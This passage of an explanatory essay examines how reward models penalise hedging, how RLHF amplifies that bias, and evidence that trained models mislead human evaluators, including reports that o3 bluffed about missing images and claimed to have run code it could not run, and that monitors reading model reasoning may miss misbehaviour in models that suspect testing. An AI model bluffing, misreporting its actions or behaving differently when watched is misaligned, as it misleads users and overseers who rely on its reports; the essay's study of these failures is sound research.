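| Question set | Hedged error beats flat error, before and after | Hedged right answer beats flat wrong answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0.7% and 60.2% | 26.5% and 68.1% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 2.4% and 47.1% | 46.3% and 73.0% |
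| Questions with plausible wrong options (PlausibleQA) | 8.3% and 76.0% | 66.8% and 81.1% |
| Mixed reasoning tasks (BigBench) | 10.0% and 55.7% | 43.0% and 66.5% |

Before the repair, this reward model scored a confident wrong answer above a hedged correct one in nearly three out of four maths comparisons. A language model trained on those scores would usually earn more reward by stating a wrong answer confidently than by hedging the correct one.

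The reward model's penalty for hedging had almost nothing to do with recognising that an answer was right and the doubt unnecessary. Fein and colleagues split the questions according to whether the reward model ranked the unhedged answers correctly. On academic questions, the top model favoured the unhedged version of the right answer 99.7% of the time when its ranking was correct and 98.6% of the time when it was wrong.

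### Removing the hedging direction

A reward model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, and its last step converts that list into a score. Fein and colleagues looked for the part of the list that registers a hedge. They fed in pairs of answers that were identical except for the hedge, averaged the activations of the hedged answers and of the flat ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction $p$. For any later answer with activations $h$, they removed whatever lay along that direction before the last step:

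$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

Here $p \cdot h$ measures how far $h$ points along $p$, and $\alpha$ sets how much of that to remove. For example, if $h = (3, 4)$, $p = (1, 0)$ and $\alpha = 1$, the result is $(0, 4)$. The repair needs no retraining and uses only about 500 examples from most of the question sets.

Hedging suited this method. A simple classifier could tell hedged from unhedged answers by their activations almost perfectly in two of the five models and fairly well in the other three. Removing a single direction reduced the classifier's accuracy to close to chance in all five.

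The repair cut the average penalty on hedged right answers to under 2 points for every model, and DeBERTa now slightly favoured them. Scores on RewardBench 2, which tests general ranking ability, changed by at most 0.6 points for the four newer models. The remaining preference for unhedged answers also became related to whether the model had ranked the answers correctly. On academic questions, the top model favoured the unhedged version of the right answer 65% of the time when its ranking was correct and 34% of the time when it was not.

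That last figure also shows a limit of the repair. When the reward model misjudges a right answer as wrong, it now rewards the answer for hedging. Removing the bias makes the reward depend more on the reward model's own judgment but does not improve that judgment, which is of little use on questions that neither the raters nor the reward model can settle.

How much of the direction to remove also depends on the model. Fein and colleagues ran a second test in which answers ended with a label of low, medium or high confidence. They measured the correlation between the label each reward model favoured and whether it had picked the right answer, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For one Skywork model, removing the whole direction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the leaderboard's top model, full removal cut it from 0.35 to 0.13, because the direction had contained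 information about correctness as well as bias. Removing half left that model's correlation unchanged. Developers can find the right amount by testing several on questions with known answers, but they cannot confirm that it also suits questions without known answers.

There is little evidence for the repair outside these tests. On RewardBench 2, Fein and colleagues took the cases where the repair changed a model's choice and had GPT-5.1 rate how much uncertainty each answer expressed. The newly favoured answers averaged 3.29 out of 10, against 2.40 for those favoured before. The repair does carry over to ordinary prompts, but these ratings do not show whether the extra doubt was justified. The researchers did not train a language model on the repaired rewards. The direction came from one hedging phrase, and a language model trained on those rewards might learn other ways of sounding sure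 that the repair does not affect.

### How training enlarges a small bias

Training amplifies any bias left in the reward. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for drifting from the starting model, ideal training multiplies the odds of a confident answer by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where the gap is the extra reward that answer receives.

If the reward model fits the raters perfectly, this multiplier is the raters' odds of choosing the confident answer, raised to the power $1/\beta$. A 70:30 preference means odds of 2.33 to 1, so at $\beta = 0.5$ the multiplier is 2.33 squared, or 5.4. The next table shows how smaller preferences grow when the starting model is equally likely to give a confident or a hedged answer.

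| Raters who choose the confident answer | Odds at β = 1 | Odds at β = 0.5 | Odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 1.1 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 58 to 1 |
| 70% | 2.3 to 1 | 5.4 to 1 | 4,800 to 1 |

The first row matches the slight penalty on hedging that Zhou and colleagues found in preference datasets. A bias that small would be easy to miss in a few hundred comparisons, but at $\beta = 0.1$ it makes the confident answer more than three times as likely as the hedged one.

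Penalties in practice can be even smaller. Leng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.01 for Llama and 0.05 for Mistral. At 0.05, the formula would turn a 70:30 preference into odds of more than 20 million to 1, but their models stopped far short of that because they made only one pass through about 20,000 prompts. Developers often rescale rewards, and only the ratio of the reward gap to $\beta$ matters, so nobody can judge the pressure from $\beta$ alone.

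The effect also depends on how often the starting model hedges. If it hedges on 90% of its answers to some kind of question, a multiplier of 5.4 raises the share of confident answers from 10% to about 38%. If it never hedges, training has no hedging to remove.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out this process in detail for sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's mistaken belief. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that show some behaviour. Ideal training weights each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward. Let $M_1$ be the average weight of those answers, $M_0$ the average weight of the rest, and $Z$ the average over all of them. Ideal training changes the share by

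$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(M_1 - M_0)}{Z}$$

The behaviour becomes more common exactly when $M_1$ is larger than $M_0$. If the optimisation is weak, this happens when answers with the behaviour have the higher average reward. If it is strong, the few highest-scoring answers determine which is larger, because the exponential gives them far more weight than the rest.

Shapira and colleagues studied agreement, so applying this to confidence is an analogy, but the algebra holds for any behaviour. It also gives a result that the simple odds formula does not show. Suppose every hedged answer to a question scores 1, while 95% of confident answers score 0 and the other 5% score 2. Confident answers score lower on average, and training at $\beta = 1$ halves their odds, but training at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies their odds by about 1,100. A reward model could therefore score hedged answers higher on average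 and still train a model to be confident. Whether this is harmful depends on whether the top-scoring 5% of confident answers are clear and correct or are the most convincing bluffs.

The experiments on sycophancy apply less readily to confidence than the algebra does. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement above correction, and that the size and sign of this gap predicted which way the model's behaviour drifted. Reward gaps favouring confident answers may not be as common or as large. The paper also derives the smallest penalty on agreement that stops it from rising above the starting model's level. This remedy suits confidence less well, because a similar penalty could hold confident wording at its starting level even when the model becomes more accurate during training and should therefore become more confident.

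Best-of-$N$ selection, which draws $N$ answers from the model and keeps the one with the highest reward, can have the same effect without any training. Shapira and colleagues show that it too makes a behaviour more common if that behaviour is overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers. If half of a model's answers are confident and the reward model scores every one of them above every hedged answer, choosing the best of eight will return a hedged answer only once in 256 tries on average.

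### Vague answers and displaced biases

A preference for confidence does not always push a model towards specific false claims, because an answer can be both confident and vague. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models also favour vague answers. A model asked about taking lithium with ibuprofen, for example, could reply that drug interactions depend on many factors and that following medical guidance is essential. This reply contains no hedge or error, but it does not help the patient. A developer who counts only false statements would see an improvement if training produced more answers like this one.

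Correcting one bias can also create another. Older reward models tended to favour long answers, so developers trained newer ones on data chosen to remove that preference. Fein and colleagues found that some of the newer models now penalise length instead. The AllenAI model picked a right answer over a wrong one 81% of the time when the right answer was concise, but only 56% of the time when the same answer was written at greater length. Overcorrecting for confidence in a similar way would produce a model that hedges everything.

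*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), by some of the same researchers, argues that correcting a single bias redirects optimisation pressure towards others. Fein and colleagues suggest that this happens because the misleading features in preference data are correlated with each other and with real quality. Length, fluency and confidence tend to occur together, and many answers that have all three are good. If developers remove the reward for confidence but leave a reward gap of 0.3 in favour of technical vocabulary, ideal training at $\beta = 0.1$ still multiplies the odds of a jargon-filled answer by 20. The model would no longer claim to be certain, but it would still seem more knowledgeable than it is.

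## Does training on such rewards trade accuracy for apparent knowledge?

Rewarding confident answers could lower a model's accuracy, because the model learns to defend whichever answer sounds best. Accuracy could also stay level while raters approve of more answers. Or it could rise because the model also gets better at the task, while its remaining errors become harder to spot.

The table shows an invented example of each outcome, per 100 answers. In every example, raters accept 90% of right answers both before and after training. Their false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accept, is 30% before training. It rises to 60% in the examples where accuracy falls or stays level, and to 70% where accuracy rises.

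| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 40 | 12 | 66 |
| Accuracy falls | 50 | 50 | 30 | 75 |
| Accuracy stays level | 60 | 40 | 24 | 78 |
| Accuracy rises | 80 | 20 | 14 | 86 |

Raters approve more answers in every case, so a developer cannot tell from rising approval which outcome has happened. Where accuracy rises, the model makes half as many errors, but raters accept 14 of them instead of 12. If $a$ is the model's accuracy and $f$ is the false-positive rate, the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted is $(1-a)f$. This share grows if training halves the number of errors but more than doubles the false-positive rate.

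### Higher approval without higher accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured accuracy, approval and the false-positive rate before and after training. They used one reading task and one programming task, both with known answers, so they could check whether people's verdicts were correct.

The reading task came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average 5,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). For each question, the researchers kept the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The researchers first trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, to imitate 531 examples, then trained it with PPO on a reward model's scores.

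They tried two reward models for this task. The task-specific one learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments about such passages. The general one learned from about 39,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors enter a prompt and choose the better of two models' replies.

The programming task came from APPS, a set of algorithm problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. Because there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, the researchers based the reward on how people check code. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests and 0 to the rest. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.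 Actual correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with people's verdicts.

Wen and colleagues hired 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering to judge the programs. They had already rejected ten readers whose practice verdicts were poor and ten programmers who cheated or were careless. The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

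| Training | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases, so these results support the outcome in which approval rises while accuracy stays level. The paper's headline figures, 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming, are percentage-point increases in the false-positive rate. For a fair comparison, the researchers calculated that rate only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

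After the model's task-specific training, readers choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the errors did not come from reduced effort. The effect was also not limited to a few gullible people, since between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the case, made more errors after the training.

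The evaluators' comments help explain why they made these mistakes. The reading model invented evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and the model's arguments sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, the invented evidence was more plausible and the arguments were more consistent. One evaluator cited the model's made-up economic statistics as a reason to agree.

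The trained programming model wrote tangled code with fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one case, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the official tests, but its clear layout let an evaluator find the mistake. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% but passed every test the evaluator wrote. A developer who checks a few outputs by hand could also mistake a faulty program for a correct one.

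Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based on whether answers were actually correct. Accuracy rose, and the false-positive rate increased much less than it had with the flawed rewards. This suggests that the models learned to mislead because the earlier rewards were flawed. But on the reading task, the correctness reward depended only on which answer the model picked, so the model was not rewarded for writing better arguments. The result could therefore have come from grading against the correct answer or just from ignoring the argument.

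### A reading test without the story

Three other researchers who wanted to build on this work read its code and found that the reading experiment had withheld evidence from both the reward model and the language model.

The reward model received the question, the two options and the language model's answer and argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. The language model received only the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average length. The researchers gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened version still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged it insufficient for 88.6% of the training questions and 86.4% of the validation questions.

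These figures leave very little room for accuracy to improve. A model that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed on the rest would get about 56% right, unless the wording of the options gave some answers away. Wen and colleagues' starting model already answered about 52% correctly.

The models barely seemed to use the stories. When the three researchers repeated the original training, the resulting models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B 88.5% of the time. In the repeated training, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, which matched one part of the original pattern.

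The researchers then corrected the set-up for the general reward model. They gave both models the full story and replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which can read much longer texts. They had the language model reason before choosing an answer, rather than answer first as in the original set-up. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions to tell it to distrust any quotation that did not match the story. In this run, reward and accuracy rose together, and accuracy went from below 50% to about 70%.

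Because this run changed several things at once, the researchers tried another that kept the new model and instructions but went back to the shortened stories and the reward model without access to the story. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, so access to the story probably accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as it had in the original set-up, so the missing evidence cannot fully explain that fall. The researchers did not test whether the new model or the new instructions had prevented it.

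They concluded that reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward instead of doing the task better, had disappeared even from this run. But they counted a run as reward hacking only if the reward rose and accuracy fell. Wen and colleagues had reported that approval rose while accuracy stayed level, and a model whose accuracy stays near 50% could still show that pattern. Only human verdicts could show whether it did, and the three researchers did not repeat the human study.

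They also did not retrain the programming model, or retrain the reading model with the task-specific reward, partly because computing power was limited. Each run with full stories needed eight large processors for about three days. They found that the training code for the programming task had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Even so, they said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result. That result is therefore the stronger part of Wen and colleagues' evidence, though it comes from one small model and ten evaluators.

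No human judged the corrected reading model's answers, so nobody knows whether its remaining errors had become harder to spot. Suppose readers accepted 70.2% of them instead of 46.7%, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment with the general reward. If accuracy rose from 50% to 70%, readers would accept about 21 errors in every 100 answers, compared with 23 before training, because the gain in accuracy would slightly outweigh the gain in persuasiveness.

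### Is a grader without the evidence realistic?

Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model on purpose, because real raters with limited time cannot check long sources either. They added that popular training software often cuts long inputs short, and that they had never instructed the models to deceive anyone or rewarded them for doing so. They considered the models' effect on human evaluators unintended, even though they had designed the reward to have flaws.

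Critics of Wen and colleagues objected that the paper presents the training as standard practice and never mentions these limits. They also pointed out that the researchers had modelled the task on earlier debate experiments, which gave judges help such as a tool for checking whether quotations were genuine. A table in the paper's appendix omits the story from the inputs of both the reward model and the language model. This is correct for the reward model, but the language model saw part of the story, so readers could hardly have understood the set-up from the table.

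The critics have a good case that the experiment does not represent ordinary RLHF, in which the reward model would normally see any document the user supplies. But many questions are unverifiable because the grader lacks the evidence. The reward model was like someone grading an AI agent's report without the logs, so it is unsurprising that a model trained this way learns to be convincing. It is more interesting that the training also made the model more convincing to people who did have the story, although they had it for only three minutes.

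Withholding the story from the language model is harder to defend. A model that has not read the relevant passage cannot learn to answer correctly, however good its grader is. The task also required it to pick an answer, so it could not respond that it lacked the information. Because the model had almost no accuracy to lose, the reading experiment provides little evidence about whether such training makes a capable model less accurate.

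A better test would give the full story to the language model and withhold it only from the grader. Neither team did this. Accuracy might still rise, since true arguments may be easier to make convincing when the story supports them. If accuracy stayed level while human approval rose, that would be much stronger evidence of a trade-off than the original result. There is no sign that RLHF lowers accuracy in general, and average accuracy rose after ordinary PPO in Leng and colleagues' experiments.

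### More right answers and more wrong ones

Comparing several generations of models gives a broader but less controlled view. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that ran the Marvin game, compared 32 models from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family and BLOOM, an open scientific project. The newest of these models date from 2023, so the results don't describe the abilities of current systems.

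The researchers tested sums of up to 100 digits, anagrams, questions about the location and size of cities, science questions, and practical tasks such as rearranging a schedule. They classed each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant responses included refusals, admissions of ignorance, and text that did not answer the question at all. Models without further training mostly produced this last kind.

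Larger models with further training gave more correct answers and avoided far fewer questions, but they also gave more wrong answers. GPT-4 avoided almost no questions. Models did not reliably avoid harder questions more often, so they got more of them wrong.

When a model avoids fewer questions, it can give both more correct answers and more wrong ones. Suppose an early model gets 20 questions out of 100 right, avoids 50 and gets 30 wrong, while a later one gets 50 right, avoids 5 and gets 45 wrong. The later model is much more accurate, and a larger share of the answers it gives are right (53% against 40%), but it also gives 15 more wrong answers. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also calculated the share of a model's failures that were wrong answers rather than avoidance. In this example, that share rises from 38% to 90%.

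In a separate study, the researchers asked people, mostly non-experts, to judge models' outputs. Participants often accepted wrong answers, even on questions people could recognise as difficult. The only questions on which they missed few errors were easy sums and a wider range of anagrams, which are simple to check. Together, the two studies are consistent with accuracy rising while people miss many of the remaining errors. But the main results of the human study compare easy questions with hard ones, not older models with newer ones, so they don't show that errors had become harder to spot.

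The comparison also cannot prove that human feedback caused the drop in avoidance, because the GPT models differed in size, training data and training method. Nine pairs of models in the LLaMA and BLOOM families offer a fairer test, since the models in each pair share the same initial training and differ only in later training. In the six BLOOM pairs, developers trained one model of each pair further on examples of many tasks, without RLHF, and avoidance fell there too. Two of the GPT models, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, were also trained without RLHF, using human-written answers and high-quality samples instead.

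Any training that teaches a model to answer in the expected form will turn some of its non-answers into wrong answers. Human feedback may strengthen this effect, and the researchers note that further training has usually penalised answers that hedge or look uncertain. They cannot tell from their data how much of the change came from that penalty.

The more recent audit *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) directly measured whether wrong answers look different from right ones, using the small language model that Apple makes available to app developers on its devices. Of 3,019 short answers to which the model attached a confidence of at least 80 out of 100, more than two-thirds were wrong. A classifier trained to pick out the right answers using 15 features that a user could see, including length, hedging, readability and stated confidence, scored 0.55, where 0.5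 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The same test gave scores between 0.54 and 0.64 for three other small models, so Apple's model was not unusual. A user with some knowledge of the subject could judge an answer by more than these features, but a user without it would get almost no warning from the wording. Pandey and colleagues tested only finished models, so their results do not show whether training on human approval made right and wrong answers look alike.

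### Answers about images that were not there

The most direct evidence of bluffing by deployed models comes from requests that no model could fulfill. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 (a report on the model's tests and risks) describes a test that removed every image from a set of questions about images. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o3, gave a deceptive response 87% of the time, compared with 9% for gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5.

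| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses when the image was missing | 87% | 9% |
| Deceptive responses when browsing tools were broken | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses on selected coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Abstentions on questions that called for one | 44% | 53% |

OpenAI counts a response as deceptive when it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. The company thinks models may pick up some of this behaviour from deceptive text in their initial training data. It also thinks models may learn in later training to be overconfident or to trick "fallible graders", even when their own reasoning shows uncertainty, because success brings a high reward. Wen and colleagues proposed this second mechanism too.

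OpenAI tried to fix this by making bluffing easy to detect during training. Its developers removed important content from users' requests, switched off tools or made them return errors, and set coding tasks with obstacles that no model could overcome. They then rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the job. A grader who knows that a chart is missing knows that any details the model gives about it are invented, even if the grader might not have been able to check a description of a real chart.

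The improvement is large, but the tests with missing images and broken tools closely resemble the training. The last row of the table shows results on AbstentionBench, a broader set of ill-posed, incomplete or unanswerable questions compiled by other researchers. The share of appropriate abstentions on this set rose only from 44% to 53%, so the model seems to have learned to admit ignorance mainly in situations like those in its training. The results are consistent with OpenAI's explanation but don't prove it, because OpenAI did not compare otherwise identical models trained with and without fallible graders.

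OpenAI also looked for deception in a large sample of conversations representative of real use. An automated monitor read the models' written reasoning and flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's as deceptive. On a separate test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and it caught 84% of deceptive cases. The rates in the conversation sample are lower than those in OpenAI's deception tests, and they give a better idea of everyday behaviour because OpenAI built those tests around known weaknesses.

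In 2025, Transluce, an independent research lab, documented a related problem in o3, whose answers described actions the model had not taken, such as running code when it had no tool to do so. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-5 card that o3 sometimes produced false statements about what actions it had taken, which tasks it had completed, or what it had experienced in the past. A user or grader who sees only the final message usually cannot check such statements.

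In its o3 system card, OpenAI gave a simpler explanation for the model's factual errors. o3 tended to make more claims overall than its predecessor, o1, so it made more accurate claims and more false ones. This resembles the pattern in the older models that Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues studied, and it could occur even if o3 were no worse than o1 at judging what it knows. The explanation suits factual questions better than invented actions, because making more claims doesn't fully explain why a model would say it ran code when it had no way to run any.

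### Newer models and the errors nobody reports

OpenAI has continued these tests. Its system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking added a check for whether models use a calculator tool to avoid giving citations, which GPT-5.1 Thinking had done. The newest comparable figures, in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), compare Astra with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On coding tasks selected to provoke dishonesty, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a task needed web search but the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this in its final message ten times as often as Astra.

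These ratios show a clear improvement but not how common the behaviour still is, since a fall from 40% to 10% and one from 4% to 1% are both fourfold. They also use a different model as the baseline, so they can't be combined with the 2025 results into a single trend.

*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes an Anthropic test much like the one with missing images. The test uses 500 prompts that require a tool the model does not have and 500 with a missing attachment or an unfilled placeholder. The summary reports that Mythos Preview scored 84.8% for not inventing tools or content. OpenAI and Anthropic use different prompts and scoring, so this figure does not show whose model bluffs less.

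OpenAI also had Sol and Astra each redo the final step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. A monitor flagged minor misbehaviour, such as overstated confidence or exaggerated success, in 19.46% of Sol's attempts and 13.62% of Astra's. Deception and concealed uncertainty were among the categories that were less common with Astra. OpenAI attributes misbehaviour in coding mainly to models being too eager to finish the task and reading users' instructions too permissively. It credits Astra's overall improvement to changes throughout training, from the initial data to the grading in reinforcement learning.

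Astra may have improved less than the fall in flags suggests. The monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, so a monitor could miss more of Astra's misbehaviour. Astra also showed signs of suspecting it was being tested in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and a model may behave better when it suspects a test. Among tasks where neither model showed such signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour, so suspicion probably does not explain the whole difference.

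Astra also made substantially fewer factual errors than Sol in conversations where users had reported a mistake by an earlier model. This is useful evidence about errors that people notice. But users are unlikely to notice or report convincing errors, so a test built from their complaints will contain few of them.

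## Why can guessing pay even when every answer is checked?

A grader who catches every error can still reward guessing if the scoring gives one point for a right answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure of an answer then earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by admitting it doesn't know. Even a blind guess at somebody's birthday, with a one in 365 chance, scores better on average than "I don't know".

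Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong scoring, whatever the test-taker believes about the right answer. This is because at least one answer always has some chance of being right, and an abstention has none. The team, from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, published a later version in *Nature* in 2026.

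OpenAI's summary of the work, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks o4-mini higher, although it made almost three times as many errors.

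### The confidence at which answering pays

Developers can change the incentive by taking points away for errors. Let $L$ be the error penalty, the points a wrong answer loses when a right one earns 1 and an abstention earns 0. A model with probability $p$ of being right can expect

$$p - (1-p)L$$

from answering. This is above zero only when $p > L/(1+L)$. The table applies the formula to 100 guesses that are each 30% likely to be right, and then rescores the two SimpleQA results, per 100 questions.

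| Error penalty | Confidence needed to answer | 100 guesses at 30% | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 30 | 22 | 24 |
| 1 | 50% | −40 | −4 | −51 |
| 3 | 75% | −180 | −56 | −201 |
| 9 | 90% | −600 | −212 | −651 |

A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score 0 and beat both models at every penalty of 1 or more, because even the cautious model was right on fewer than half of the questions it chose to answer (22 of 48). But these penalties were applied after the models had answered, so the results show how many points the models' habits would lose, but not how either model would behave if the instructions had mentioned a penalty.

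A small penalty for wrong answers may also fail to discourage guessing. A model that is 30% sure breaks even at a penalty of 0.43, so it should still guess if the penalty is 0.25.

The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow published it for pattern-recognition machines in a 1970 paper on the trade-off between errors and rejections. Chow's machine declines to classify an input when the probability of its most likely label falls below a threshold set by the penalties for errors and rejections. In the scoring above, a rejection loses 1 point relative to a right answer and an error loses $1+L$, so the machine should reject whenever its chance of error exceeds $1/(1+L)$, the same threshold as before.

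Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities. A model that is 80% confident but right only half the time would answer at $L=3$ and lose an average of one point per question. The rule also assumes that the grader catches every wrong answer. If the grader checks only a few answers, the confidence threshold for answering drops.

### Why there is so much to guess about

Kalai and colleagues trace many factual errors to a model's initial training on text, before any grader is involved. Their argument compares producing a statement with judging one. Any language model can serve as a judge: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold, and otherwise call it an error. Now test this judge on a mixture, half of it valid statements and half random plausible errors. If $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own output that is false and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the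 judge's error rate, then

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements. For birthdays their ratio is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures a kind of miscalibration by comparing how often real text and the model's own text land above the threshold. Initial training pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because a model with a large $\delta$ could fit its training text better just by rescaling its probabilities. That leaves the judge's error rate, so a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will produce false ones.

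Facts that follow no pattern are the clearest case, because a model can learn them only by seeing them. The researchers use a method from Alan Turing, which takes the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample as an estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. So if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. It will know Einstein's birthday, which appears many times. But when they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

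None of this makes false answers inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a lookup table with a calculator attached would never err if it said "I don't know" to every question it could not answer. It would imitate ordinary text badly, but developers do not need the finished model to be a perfect imitator. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, says later training could in principle reduce the error rate to zero, and he blames the remaining errors on tests that mark "I don't know" as harshly as an error.

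### Tests that give no credit for doubt

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine score each answer as right or wrong and give nothing for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate answers from 1 to 10, and under its rubric an abstention may score lower than a passable answer that contains invented facts. Several of the nine also use language models as graders, and these may occasionally mark a bluff as correct.

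OpenAI accepts that evaluations do not directly cause false answers, but argues that developers build models to climb leaderboards, which favour guessing. This explanation is plausible, but the 2025 paper does not test it, and Vempala describes the work as entirely theoretical. RLVR can encourage guessing more directly, because the right-or-wrong score is itself the reward used in training.

Some tests do penalise errors. AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, subtracts a point for each wrong answer and none for an abstention, which makes the threshold for answering 50%. Kalai and colleagues think that adding more tests like this will not be enough while the main ones still reward guessing. They would rather change the main tests so that every question includes an instruction to answer only if more than $t$ confident, because a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$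 points. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. Some human exams, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have announced penalties in much the same way.

The argument for stating the penalty for wrong answers in each question is that it removes a dispute about values. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores best under some penalties and a bold one under others, and developers can keep arguing about which penalty is fair. Once the question states the penalty, a single model could in principle score best under all of them by adjusting when it answers. An auditor could test for this by comparing the model's errors and abstentions across penalties, without asking the model how confident it is.

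Models from 2025 kept answering even when told that errors would be penalised. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 models school maths, medical and hard science questions, told them that an error would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, and allowed them to abstain. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% wrong. A model that gets 90% right and 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question when the penalty is 100. Even if the models could not tell which of their answers were wrong, their best policy at that penalty would have been to answer nothing. Newer models may well do better, since gpt-5-thinking-mini was already abstaining on half of SimpleQA. The result still suggests that stating a scoring rule in a test changes models' behaviour little until developers train them to follow it.

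### Training with three scores instead of two

The obvious way to train for this is to include the penalty in the reward. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, and compared this with a two-valued reward that gave −1 for both wrong answers and abstentions. Training used GRPO, which compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same question.

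If a group consists of one abstention and one wrong answer, the two-valued reward scores both −1, so neither is above average and the model learns nothing from the group. The three-valued reward puts the abstention above average and makes it more likely. A group with $R$ right and $W$ wrong answers has an average above zero when $R > LW$. An abstention, which scores 0, is then below average and becomes less likely. When $R < LW$, it becomes more likely. The two cases meet where right answers make up $L/(1+L)$ of the answers given. Training therefore applies Chow's threshold without requiring the model to report its confidence, although the model still has to learn to recognise which questions fall above the threshold and which fall below it.

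The next table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, averaged over four sets of factual questions. In half of the tests the model also received retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents: before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| No documents: two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| No documents: three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
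| Documents: before training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Documents: two-valued reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| Documents: three-valued reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

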